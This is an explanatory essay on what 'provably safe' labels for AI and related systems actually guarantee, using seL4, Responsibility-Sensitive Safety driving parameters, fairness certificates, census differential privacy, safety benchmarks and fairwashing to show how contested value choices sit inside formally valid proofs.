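# "Provably safe" labels and the legitimacy of contested value choices in AI

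## What a safety proof establishes and what the label is feared to add

Formal verification is a set of methods for proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property. Engineers have long used it on aircraft controllers, medical devices and operating system kernels. Some AI researchers now want AI systems to have the same kind of guarantee, and "provably safe" has become a common shorthand for that aim.

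A safety proof shows that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The people who write the specification make some value choices, meaning choices that reasonable people dispute on ethical or political grounds, such as how large a risk of death is acceptable and what counts as harm. Critics fear that the public will mistake the proof for proof that the system is safe or fair, and will stop asking who made those choices and how.

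### How a formal proof works

A lift's doors must never open while the car is moving. A tester would run the lift many times and watch the doors. An engineer using formal verification would write down every state the controller can be in and every step it can take between states. The engineer would then prove that the lift starts in an acceptable state and that no step leads from an acceptable state to one where the doors are open and the car is moving. If both hold, the lift can never reach the bad state, however long it runs and whatever buttons people press.

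*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on AI safety and fairness, explains that testing checks particular scenarios, while verification covers all possible cases within a given model, and its guarantees are "only as good as the model". If the engineer's list of states left out a jammed door sensor, the proof would remain valid, but the doors could still open while the car was moving.

The same caution applies to the specification. Developers of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs may touch), spent about 25 person-years proving that its code does what an abstract specification describes. *Provable Security*, by Klein, Murray and other members of that team, warns that this is easy to misread: "the proof says only that the code will follow the specification". When the team later checked whether the specification enforced proper access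 control, they found two real security violations in it. One let a program turn read-only rights into read-write rights. Neither mattered in systems built the way the designers by then intended, but a developer who had not read the specification closely could have relied on a protection that was not there.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how proofs of this kind might extend to AI. Its proposals share three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces or checks the proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model. The examples range from fairly contained applications, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, to a "climate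 agent" whose geoengineering plans would verifiably stabilise the climate.

An appendix defines this formally. The system's policy π is the rule by which it picks actions, given what it has observed and done so far, and m is the world model. A specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a value between 0 and 1, which one might read as the probability that the system stays within the rules. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in "some permissible set". An absolute proof is the special case in which a violation has zero probability within the model. In other cases, the guarantee can be an upper bound on that probability.

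So the verifier proves that, if the world model holds, the system satisfies the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say this, and a footnote in their paper shows how much the guarantee can depend on that condition. Suppose the world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, over n steps. A system that provably complies within the model will then comply in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that minimum is about 90% after 1,000 steps and about 37% after 10,000. The true probabilities may be higher, since a wrong model need not lead to a violation, but these guarantees are much weaker than what most people would call proof.

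For general-purpose AI, all this remains a research aim. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions, but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents built from large language models, finds that automatically translating ordinary-language requirements into formal ones tends to produce statements that are well formed but have the wrong meaning, so a proof built on them "risks false assurance".

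Proof looks more feasible for the software and hardware around the models. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), AI coding agents could cut the labour of verification enough to make it practical for many infrastructure components where it was previously infeasible. If so, many of the early AI products that can honestly claim a proof will have one that covers only a component, and buyers could easily think it covers the whole product.

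### Building the system right and building the right system

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* explains verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" In its account, developers specify the properties they want, validate that those properties are desirable, design and implement the system, and then verify that it meets the specification. The proof comes last and takes as given the outcome of the first two steps, which are where people disagree. The document calls disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though one that voting and other accepted procedures can manage.

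Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes four levels in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. From top to bottom, they are properties, the things that should always or never be true; the specification, in the narrower sense of a description of what the system does; the implementation, which does it; and reality. He attributes much of the difficulty of formal methods to the gaps between neighbouring levels. In his scheme, the 25 person-years of proof for seL4 showed that the implementation matched the specification, while the two violations arose between the specification and the access-control property that everyone had assumed it enforced.

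The gap between the model and the hardware causes trouble too. Proofs about software usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, and "row-hammer" attacks break this assumption by exploiting the physics of the chip. Such an attack refutes the separate, empirical claim that the machine behaves like the model. It does not refute the proof, as Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, because the proof is a deduction about the model and is still sound.

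Hatfield-Dodds does not oppose formal verification, but he thinks guaranteed safe AI only shifts the problem to convincing him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but explicit assumptions don't help someone who reads only the label.

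### Who sets the acceptable risk

All four of Hatfield-Dodds's levels start from properties that somebody has already chosen. Dalrymple and colleagues address that choice in the first condition of their main definition, which says that the specification should encode societal risk criteria, "ideally" settled by collective deliberation. (The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple's employer when the paper came out, has funded work on such deliberation.) But "ideally" allows a specification that a company wrote alone, and the formal version in the appendix drops the condition. The verifier there takes in a policy and a world model, and neither contains information about how anyone chose ψ or the permissible set. The proof is therefore the same whether a citizens' assembly or a single engineer chose a given bound.

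The mathematics also cannot settle what the words in a specification ought to mean. The same paper calls harm "a vague predicate", because people dispute whether someone has been harmed at all in some edge cases. Its tentative formal definition compares an outcome with a "default" level of wellbeing that someone must supply as part of the model.

The risk limit chosen for a safety proof can greatly change how much harm the proof allows. Suppose an AI system exposes one million people to some risk of death, and its developer proves, relative to an agreed world model, that nobody's risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year. That bound allows up to 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 expected deaths a year. A rival developer proves a bound of 1 in 1,000,000 for the same number of people, which allows one. Both proofs may be flawless, and both developers could call their systems provably safe.

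Regulators already work with figures in this range. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace risks, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes the HSE document as widely used in industry. The upper limit of tolerable risk is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", and 1 in 1,000 for workers. Actual risks are usually far lower. For example, deaths from the use of gas in Great Britain ran at about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s. The limits come from deliberation and negotiation, and reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders" as well as what is practicable. HSE does not present them as scientific findings. It also expects operators to reduce risks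 below the limit wherever that is reasonably practicable, so a system that provably stayed just under 1 in 10,000 would meet the limit but not necessarily this further requirement.

Even measuring risk by the expected number of deaths involves a hidden choice. In a population of one million, a hundred deaths a year in scattered accidents and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of everyone dying at once satisfy the same limit on individual risk. A "societal risk curve", which Dalrymple and colleagues mention, would distinguish the two cases by setting a permitted frequency for each size of disaster, but somebody would have to choose those frequencies.

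### Two senses of legitimacy

A developer who settles on 1 in 10,000 exercises a kind of power over the million people exposed. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an article in political philosophy, opens with the questions of why people put up with power and whether they should. These questions correspond to two senses of legitimacy. In the empirical sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces to the sociologist Max Weber, an arrangement is legitimate if the people under it believe it is rightful. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe. Philosophers disagree about the standard, particularly about whether a fair procedure is enough or the substance of the decision also matters.

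A survey can measure empirical legitimacy, but establishing normative legitimacy requires an argument about what the developer owed to the people exposed and facts about what the developer did.

Some theorists doubt that the line is so sharp. David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing it legitimate is not enough. With a safety label, for example, someone may accept the 1 in 10,000 bound because she thinks mathematicians proved it was the right one. Her acceptance is real and a pollster would count it, but it rests on a mistake, and she might well withdraw it if she learned that nobody had proved this.

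### The four claims

The worry about "provably safe" labels runs together four claims that need different evidence.

1. Conformance and safety come apart: a system can satisfy its specification and still do serious harm.
2. Audiences over-read the label, taking it to claim more than the certificate behind it states.
3. Scrutiny of the specification falls as a result.
4. Those who chose the specification gain a legitimacy they have not earned.

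Reading too much into a label and deferring to the developer can each happen without the other. People might over-read the label and still demand to know who set the bound, or they might defer to a developer because of its reputation even if nobody misreads the label.

The seL4 violations and row-hammer leave little doubt that a system can be proved to conform to its specification and still be unsafe. It is still an open question how often this happens and how serious the failures are. Records of verified systems failing in ways their proofs did not cover would make the claim more important. It would be only a technicality if the specifications and models of many verified systems held up in use.

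Murray and van Oorschot assert that many non-experts take "proved secure" as a guarantee against all possible attacks. They report that in February 2018 Google listed over 8,300 pages mentioning seL4 alongside terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free". This is only suggestive, because a page denying that seL4 is bug free would also match the search. Members of the seL4 project evidently expect the mistake. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick tells her audience that "verified" does not imply zero bugs. A proper test would show people the label, ask what they think it covers, and compare their answers with the certificate and with the answers of people who saw an ordinary claim that the system had been tested. If people read the label narrowly or dismissed it as advertising, that would weaken the claim that they over-read it.

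The opposing view about scrutiny is that a proof draws more attention to the specification. Murray and van Oorschot quote the view that a formal guarantee "concentrates" the remaining doubt on the assumptions, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that their approach makes democratic oversight easier because outsiders can read and challenge a written specification. Both sides could be right if auditors look harder at the assumptions while customers and voters stop looking. A fall in the total number of questions would prove little, because a proof is supposed to spare people from inspecting the code. The evidence has to concern questions about the specification from people who had some chance of changing it.

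Showing that the label confers unearned legitimacy requires evidence for an empirical claim and an argument for a normative one. The empirical claim is that the label makes people more willing to accept the developer's right to choose, which an experiment could test. The normative claim is that the way the developer chose did not merit this acceptance, which requires examining the process and arguing about what it should have been. The charge fails if acceptance depends more on the quality of the process than on the presence of a label, or if the deliberation took place and was good. The developer need not have acted in bad faith, but when a developer encourages the misreading, critics call it safety-washing, which means presenting something as a safety achievement when it is not one or is much less of one.

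## Formal analysis: one valid proof, several contestable settings

The access-control violations in seL4's specification were oversights, but value choices can lead to harm even when nobody has made a mistake. This can happen with a rule for how closely a self-driving car may follow another, or with a certificate that a lender's model treats people fairly.

### Deriving a safe following distance

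Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving from Mobileye, which makes self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, offered it as an alternative to judging safety by mileage. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. They calculate that a company would have to drive a self-driving car about 30 billion miles to show statistically that the car was a thousand times safer than a human driver, and would have to start again whenever it changed the software.

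RSS instead starts from the legal "duty of care", which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turns it into rules precise enough for proof. One rule is not to hit someone from behind, and RSS derives the safe following distance from it.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v behind another car travelling at speed u. The front car suddenly brakes at rate B, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it spends that time speeding up at rate a. It then brakes at rate b or harder until it stops. (The paper writes these three rates as a_max,brake, a_max,accel and a_min,brake.)

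While it is reacting, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed s covers s²/(2b) before it stops, so the rear car needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b). The front car covers u²/(2B). To avoid a collision, the rear car must start at least this far behind:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

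This compares only where the two cars end up, so the proof must also rule out a collision on the way, which it does by assuming that B is greater than b. With that assumption, once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Induction extends the result to a whole journey. A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car's "proper response" is to accelerate at no more than a during the response time and then brake at no less than b until the gap is safe again. Every dangerous episode begins from a safe gap, so it ends without a collision, and so does the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, and proves that no collisions occur.

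The original proof assumes that B exceeds b, but the statement of the formula omits this condition. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that if the rear car has the better brakes, the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still moving. For example, with both cars at 30 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 8 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the rear car needs about 2.9 m. They added a correction for these cases.

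### Two settings and who pays for them

In this example, two cars are travelling on a motorway, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and B is 8 m/s². Here are two choices of the other numbers that satisfy the condition in the proof.

| | Cautious setting | Tight setting |
|---|---|---|
| Response time ρ | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration while reacting, a | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Guaranteed braking, b | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
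| Distance covered while reacting | 31.50 m | 15.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 136.13 m | 80.08 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Minimum gap | 111.4 m | 39.1 m |

The theorem holds for both settings, though one gap is almost three times as long as the other.

The cautious setting mostly slows other people down. If every car were five metres long and kept the longer gap, a lane would carry about 930 cars an hour, down from about 2,450 at the shorter gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry that overly defensive driving would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

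The tight setting shifts the burden towards whoever is in a crash when its assumptions fail. If worn or wet brakes manage only 4 m/s² instead of the 6 the developer assumed, then in the worst case the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 18 m/s, or 64 km/h. The people in the front car bear much of that risk but had no say in choosing b.

Engineering differences could justify part of the gap between the settings. A computer may well react faster than a person, and a shorter following distance is justified if the car can brake at 6 m/s² every time. But braking performance varies, so someone has to decide how much worse-than-usual braking b should allow for. Setting B also involves a value judgment, because researchers can measure how hard drivers brake, but someone still has to decide how many of the hardest-braking drivers the model may ignore. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge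 the trade-off, noting that if B were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as already stationary.

### Blame and harm

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It does not promise that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop one of them from hitting it. Avoiding such situations altogether would mean "staying in the parking lot". If every road user complied with RSS's rules and assumptions, there would be no accidents, but real road users don't always comply.

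The settings also help determine what counts as causing an accident. Suppose a car follows at 39.1 m under the tight setting, and the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child. The rear car brakes at 6 m/s², as its settings require, and hits the front car at about 42 km/h. If the rear car had no evasive manoeuvre available, the front driver is responsible under RSS because she braked harder than B, which is 8 m/s² in this setting. If B had been 10 m/s², the required gap would have been 50.3 m, and the rear car would have been at fault for following too closely. A company that chooses B therefore helps determine when its own cars are to blame.

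A car can also hit a pedestrian without being at fault. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. If she steps out while the car is still a safe distance away, the car must brake. If she steps out later and the car hits her, "the vehicle is not responsible". The paper concludes that the car can drive at normal speed here even though she might step out. Many people would accept that rule on a fast road, but some would want the car to slow down near a school.

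Defenders of RSS have a good reason for making the guarantee conditional. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post that uses RSS as an example of guaranteed safe AI, argues that we call people safe drivers even though someone else could crash into them. If safety required that nobody could ever hit the car, no car could be safe. But the condition is easy to omit. The post originally said that cars following the rules would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. Its author later changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for meteors and lightning.

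Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for almost 30 years, thinks the distinction matters a great deal in practice. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so they keep hitting it from behind. None of the crashes is its fault, but it crashes twice as often as a human driver, and its passengers are just as injured as if it had been to blame. He would count all deaths per mile, whoever was at fault, and track blame separately. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue more broadly in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that industry definitions of safety focus on specific, identified hazards and assume a human supervisor, so they need rethinking for cars that drive themselves in an open world.

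Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and one of RSS's inventors, rejected the charge that the model was designed to protect manufacturers from liability. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), he points out that RSS forbids a car from hitting a vehicle that blocks a junction, even if the car has a green light. It also lets a car break traffic law to avoid a collision, for instance by crossing a solid line. These are real duties to avoid harm as well as blame, and they address the crudest version of the criticism. They don't address Koopman's thought experiment, in which the robotaxi may have followed every rule. Shashua's forecast of a 1,000-fold improvement in safety would also leave out the robotaxi's crashes, because it concerns collisions "caused by" a properly engineered self-driving car.

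Shashua also describes a contestable choice that involves no number. RSS does not let a car escape one collision by causing another, even if the second looks much less serious. He argues that judgements of severity are subjective and might miss something, such as a baby in the back seat. But the rule also stops a car from scraping an empty parked vehicle to avoid a fatal crash. He adds that society could change this part of the model.

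### Choosing the settings in public

Even if everyone agreed about blame, no single set of numbers would suit every road. Koopman and colleagues calculate the minimum gap between two cars at 25 m/s under different braking assumptions. The gap is about 40 m when both cars can brake hard, but more than 700 m when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. Other drivers would be unlikely to tolerate the larger gap on a dry summer day. There is also always some chance that a run of bad sensor readings will cause a crash.

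Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow segments and proving safety within each. The car may still pick the wrong segment, and they would treat that uncertainty as a matter of probability. For example, on a street lined with parked cars, a child could be behind any of them, but if the car always assumed one was, traffic would never move. This seems a sensible way to organise the engineering, but someone still has to decide how likely a hidden child must be before the car slows down.

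Supporters of RSS argue that a formula at least makes such choices explicit, as Dalrymple and colleagues argue for world models. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote in the original paper that regulation should set the parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which formalises RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", since it depends on what a particular society accepts. This is in tension with Mobileye's fact sheet *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, which presents the model as a starting point for a "universal definition" of safe driving.

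Regulators have already fixed some of these numbers. The IEEE slide deck *Overview of P2846* (2022) cites a German regulation under which a car may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that figure would add about 11 m to each gap in the table. The deck also cites a United Nations regulation that treats any braking above 5 m/s² by an automatic lane-keeping system as an emergency manoeuvre. By that standard, only the tight setting depends on emergency braking.

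The IEEE, a professional body that publishes engineering standards, has tried to make such assumptions more systematic. Its standard 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in each of a set of scenarios. An earlier status report, IEEE (2021), includes braking capability and response time among these assumptions. Agreeing on the list does not settle what values to use, and a separate guide from 2024 covers how to find suitable ones. According to the working group's web page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard leaves out errors of perception and prediction and "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios".

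Anyone can put different numbers into the RSS formula and see who gains and loses, which is much harder with a neural network that learned its following distance from examples. But the formula doesn't ensure that anyone does this before the cars are on the road.

### A certificate of individual fairness

Lenders tend to keep their models secret, so loan applicants usually have less to examine than people arguing about RSS. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a lender prove a claim about its model's fairness without revealing the model.

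The lender proves "local individual fairness", which is based on the idea that similar people should get the same decision. A model is ε-individually fair for a given applicant if everyone within distance ε of her would get the same decision as she does. The distance depends on details such as income and ignores sensitive features such as race and gender. So if her certificate gives a positive ε, changing her race or gender alone would not have changed her result, and neither would a small enough change in her other details.

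To calculate ε, the system measures, for every combination of the sensitive features, how far the applicant's other details are from the nearest point where the decision would flip. It then reports the smallest of these distances. The neural networks divide the space of possible applicants into flat-sided regions and apply a linear rule in each, so the search can work outwards from the applicant's region until it reaches a boundary where the decision changes. FairProof uses a shortcut that may underestimate the distance but never overestimates it.

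Cryptography lets applicants check the result. The lender first publishes a commitment, a string of data that ties the lender to one model without revealing it, so the lender cannot secretly use different models for different customers. The lender then gives each applicant a zero-knowledge proof, which lets her verify that the certificate was calculated correctly from the committed model without learning anything else about that model. On a standard dataset of German credit applicants, generating each certificate took 1.17 minutes on average.

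### A lender that looks only at postcodes

A hypothetical lender approves applicants by postcode alone. The approved area includes 60 of the 100 applicants from group A and 30 of the 100 from group B, so the approval rates are 60% and 30%.

Suppose group membership is the only sensitive feature. The model records postcode as 1 inside the approved area and 0 outside, and approves anyone whose value is above 0.5. Every applicant is 0.5 away from the point where the decision changes, and switching an applicant's group doesn't affect the decision. All 200 applicants could get a certificate with the same positive ε, including the 70 people from group B whom the lender turned down.

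If postcode is now added to the list of sensitive features, it no longer counts towards the distance. Two people who differ only in postcode are then at distance zero and should get the same decision, but they get different decisions if one lives in the approved area and the other outside it. The definition therefore fails for every applicant at every ε, even zero, although the model and its decisions have not changed.

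Yadav and colleagues say that a domain expert can provide the measure of similarity, but expertise doesn't settle what belongs on the list. The lender might argue that postcode helps it estimate property values, and so its chance of getting its money back. An applicant from group B might answer that past discrimination decided where her family could live. Treating postcode as sensitive would accept her argument, but it would also stop the lender from using postcode for any purpose, even an innocent one. A lender that left postcode off the list just to pass would be "fairwashing", or making an unfair model look fair, but another lender could leave it off in good faith.

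A different certificate would check the gap in approval rates. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) offers zero-knowledge proofs of group fairness, which compares outcomes across groups. One of its measures, demographic parity, requires the difference between approval rates to stay within a public threshold θ. Someone has to choose θ, as with B. The postcode lender has a difference of 0.30, so it fails if θ is 0.10 and passes if θ is 0.30.

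The lender can also pass the group test but fail individual fairness. Suppose it closes the gap by approving 30 more people from group B who live outside the approved area, while still refusing the 40 people from group A who also live outside it. Both approval rates are now 60%, so the lender passes the group test even if θ is zero. But the lender would have refused those 30 people if they had belonged to group A, so individual fairness fails for them even with postcode off the list. The lender can't satisfy everyone by collecting more proofs, because the definitions conflict.

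Much of the technical work in this field aims to stop lenders from cheating on whichever fairness definition they have adopted. An earlier system, Confidential-PROFITT, proves that a lender trained its model with a particular fairness method. Franzese and colleagues point out that a dishonest lender could pass this test by building an artificially easy dataset, or pass other audits by showing the auditor one model and using another on customers. OATH guards against both by also checking decisions on real customers' queries, which improves verification that the lender meets its chosen definition but not validation of the definition itself.

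Secrecy makes the choice harder to challenge than it is with RSS. A refused applicant can check that her FairProof certificate is correct, but she can't learn from it that postcode alone decided her case. She would need to know that before she could ask why postcode was not on the list.

Yadav and colleagues hope that certificates will increase consumers' trust, and Shashua wanted RSS to lead to a formal "seal of safety". We can't learn from the calculations how people would interpret either one. An applicant with a valid certificate might conclude only that the lender ignored her group membership, or she might think the lender approves both groups at similar rates.

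## Critical argument: mathematical authority and safety-washing

Critics of "provably safe" labels expect many applicants to draw the stronger conclusion, that the lender approves both groups at similar rates. They argue that very few people can check a proof, so most rely on mathematics' reputation for certainty and neutrality. People then extend that reputation to the settings inside the proof, such as the lender's list of sensitive features. If they think the list follows from the mathematics, they have no reason to ask who drew it up. And if they think the lender got the list right, they will be more willing to let it draw up the next one.

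Any of these steps could fail. People might distrust mathematics that a lender has paid for, or admire the proof and still ask about the list. Most of the support for the argument comes from research on other sources of reassurance, such as official statistics, audits and benchmark scores, and not all of it applies to proofs.

### Why institutions turn to numbers

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that institutions often turn to numbers because their position is weak. Officials can rely on their own judgement when people trust it, but when they face powerful and suspicious outsiders, they do better with a method that seems to leave no room for judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis for dams and flood defences while rival agencies and business interests were fighting its projects.

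AI developers are in a similar position. Many people suspect them of putting profit before safety, and a theorem looks even less like a judgement call than a cost-benefit ratio does. But Porter's history also counts against part of the critical argument. The Corps's opponents kept contesting its projects even after they saw numbers, and that pressure pushed the Corps towards stricter methods.

Michael Power, who studies accounting, made a related argument about inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997). An auditor often can't check an organisation's work directly, so she checks whether it has procedures for checking itself. Outsiders hear that the organisation passed and feel reassured, though they have learned little about its work. Formal verification deserves more credit, because the seL4 team did prove something about the code itself. But in both cases the public may hear only that somebody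 checked, with few details of what the check covered.

### The number behind the census

In *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) examine technical details that can determine how a system affects people but that outsiders rarely notice. These include simplified models that make a proof possible, unproved assumptions, and numerical parameters. They argue that debates about technology usually focus more on how researchers model a problem than on these details.

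One danger they describe is a "pretense of formalism", in which a parameter that somebody picked for social reasons can look like a mathematical fact. When people say that programmers write programs and design algorithms, it is obvious that somebody made decisions, which is harder to see when the choice appears as a Greek letter in a formula.

The main example is differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. The publisher adds enough random noise to the results that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller value of the parameter ε gives stronger privacy but noisier statistics.

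The words "differentially private" mean little without the value of ε. At ε = 1.61, for example, a fair coin counts as indistinguishable from one that lands heads 90% of the time. The two coins differ most in their probability of tails, 0.5 versus 0.1, which is a factor of 5, and ln 5 is about 1.61. For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau set ε at 19.61, which allows a factor of more than 300 million. This is a worst-case bound, and people's actual privacy may be much better. But the proof is equally valid at 0.1, 1.61 and 19.61, just as the RSS theorem holds for both following distances.

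When the Bureau defended its method in court, it used supporting documents that described differential privacy as "mathematically grounded" and emphasized that statisticians could understand what privacy they could provably offer. Judson and Feigenbaum accept this but point out that it omits the social choice of where to set the limits. Porter's work would lead us to expect roughly this defense from an agency under attack.

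The choice of ε can be casual. In an earlier Census Bureau project, a group looked at graphs of privacy against accuracy and picked a value that gave enough accuracy. They then tripled it so that researchers could release more results without going back to a committee for permission. Judson and Feigenbaum also cite interviews in which some practitioners admitted to Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and her colleagues that their choice was "completely arbitrary".

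The census shows, however, that a formal guarantee does not always end debate. The Bureau's use of differential privacy led to lawsuits and a long academic dispute, much of it about the consequences of choosing 19.61. Many critics thought the Bureau had given up a great deal of accuracy for very little privacy. Because census results affect political representation and public spending, objectors had strong reasons to act and some could afford to go to court, whereas a refused loan applicant usually has far fewer means of challenging a decision.

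Experts can also pass over these details. Judson and Feigenbaum examined three influential law articles on privacy, discrimination and accountability. They found thorough analysis of modelling choices but little discussion of parameters and technical assumptions, even though computer scientists had co-written one of the articles. Three hand-picked articles can only illustrate the point, and Judson and Feigenbaum think the omissions made sense for an audience of lawyers.

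### Safety-washing, from the summit to the benchmarks

Critics who allege safety-washing go further and claim that somebody benefits from the misunderstanding. Adam Scholl used the term in a 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He modelled it on "greenwashing", the practice of companies exaggerating how much they do for the environment.

The term soon entered debates about government policy. In November 2023, political leaders and technology companies met at Bletchley Park in England for an AI safety summit. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece from a Dutch research programme, accused the summit of lending legitimacy to a mistaken idea of safety. It argued that companies were trying to make the models themselves safe, although harm arises from how models interact with people and other systems. Roel Dobbe of Delft University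 of Technology called a safe frontier model an "oxymoron". The piece also criticised the summit for leaving out groups that AI systems already harm, and called for a more inclusive way to negotiate acceptable risks.

That complaint is close to the worry about unearned legitimacy, but the authority here came from prime ministers, not mathematics. The piece doesn't show what the public concluded from the summit. It also argues that certifying frontier models can never make them safe, because nobody understands what such complex software should and should not do. This may be a good objection to certifying a chatbot, but it has less force against a proof about a small, well-understood component.

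In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the charge easier to measure by asking whether safety benchmarks really measure a model's general capabilities. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test results. They then calculated how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

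| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
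| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem.

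A high correlation doesn't prove that a gain in safety is fake. If a larger model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users are better off, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties, but they argue that it makes other dangers worse, as the WMDP result suggests, so overall risk may not fall. Their correlations also come from models available by 2024, such as Llama 3. They recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change, and the figures may well differ for today's models.

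The paper shows that companies could mislead people with these benchmarks, but it doesn't test whether anyone was misled. It does give one example of a caveat being lost. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous questions meant to reveal bias. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported them as a safety measure. Customers are unlikely to keep better track of the caveats on a certificate than an AI company did with this test.

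### Building a fair explanation for an unfair model

A company can also give a misleading account of how its system makes decisions. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai et al., 2019) shows how to do this systematically. In its scenario, a company with a secret, unfair model faces a group of people who demand to know how the model judged them. The company gives them a simple set of rules that produces nearly the same decisions but looks much fairer.

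The postcode lender approves 60 of the 100 applicants from group A and 30 of the 100 from group B. It could try this by publishing rules that would approve 50 and 40. Those rules can differ from the real model on as few as 20 of the 200 decisions, so they "explain" 90% of what the lender did, but under them the gap between the groups is 10 percentage points instead of 30.

To find such rules, Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program called LaundryML. It searches through lists of if-then rules for those with the lowest value of

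(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λK

Here, error is the share of decisions on which the rules and the model disagree, unfairness is the gap in outcomes between two groups, and K is the number of rules. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair, and a higher λ favours shorter lists. The company can then pick the candidate that suits it best.

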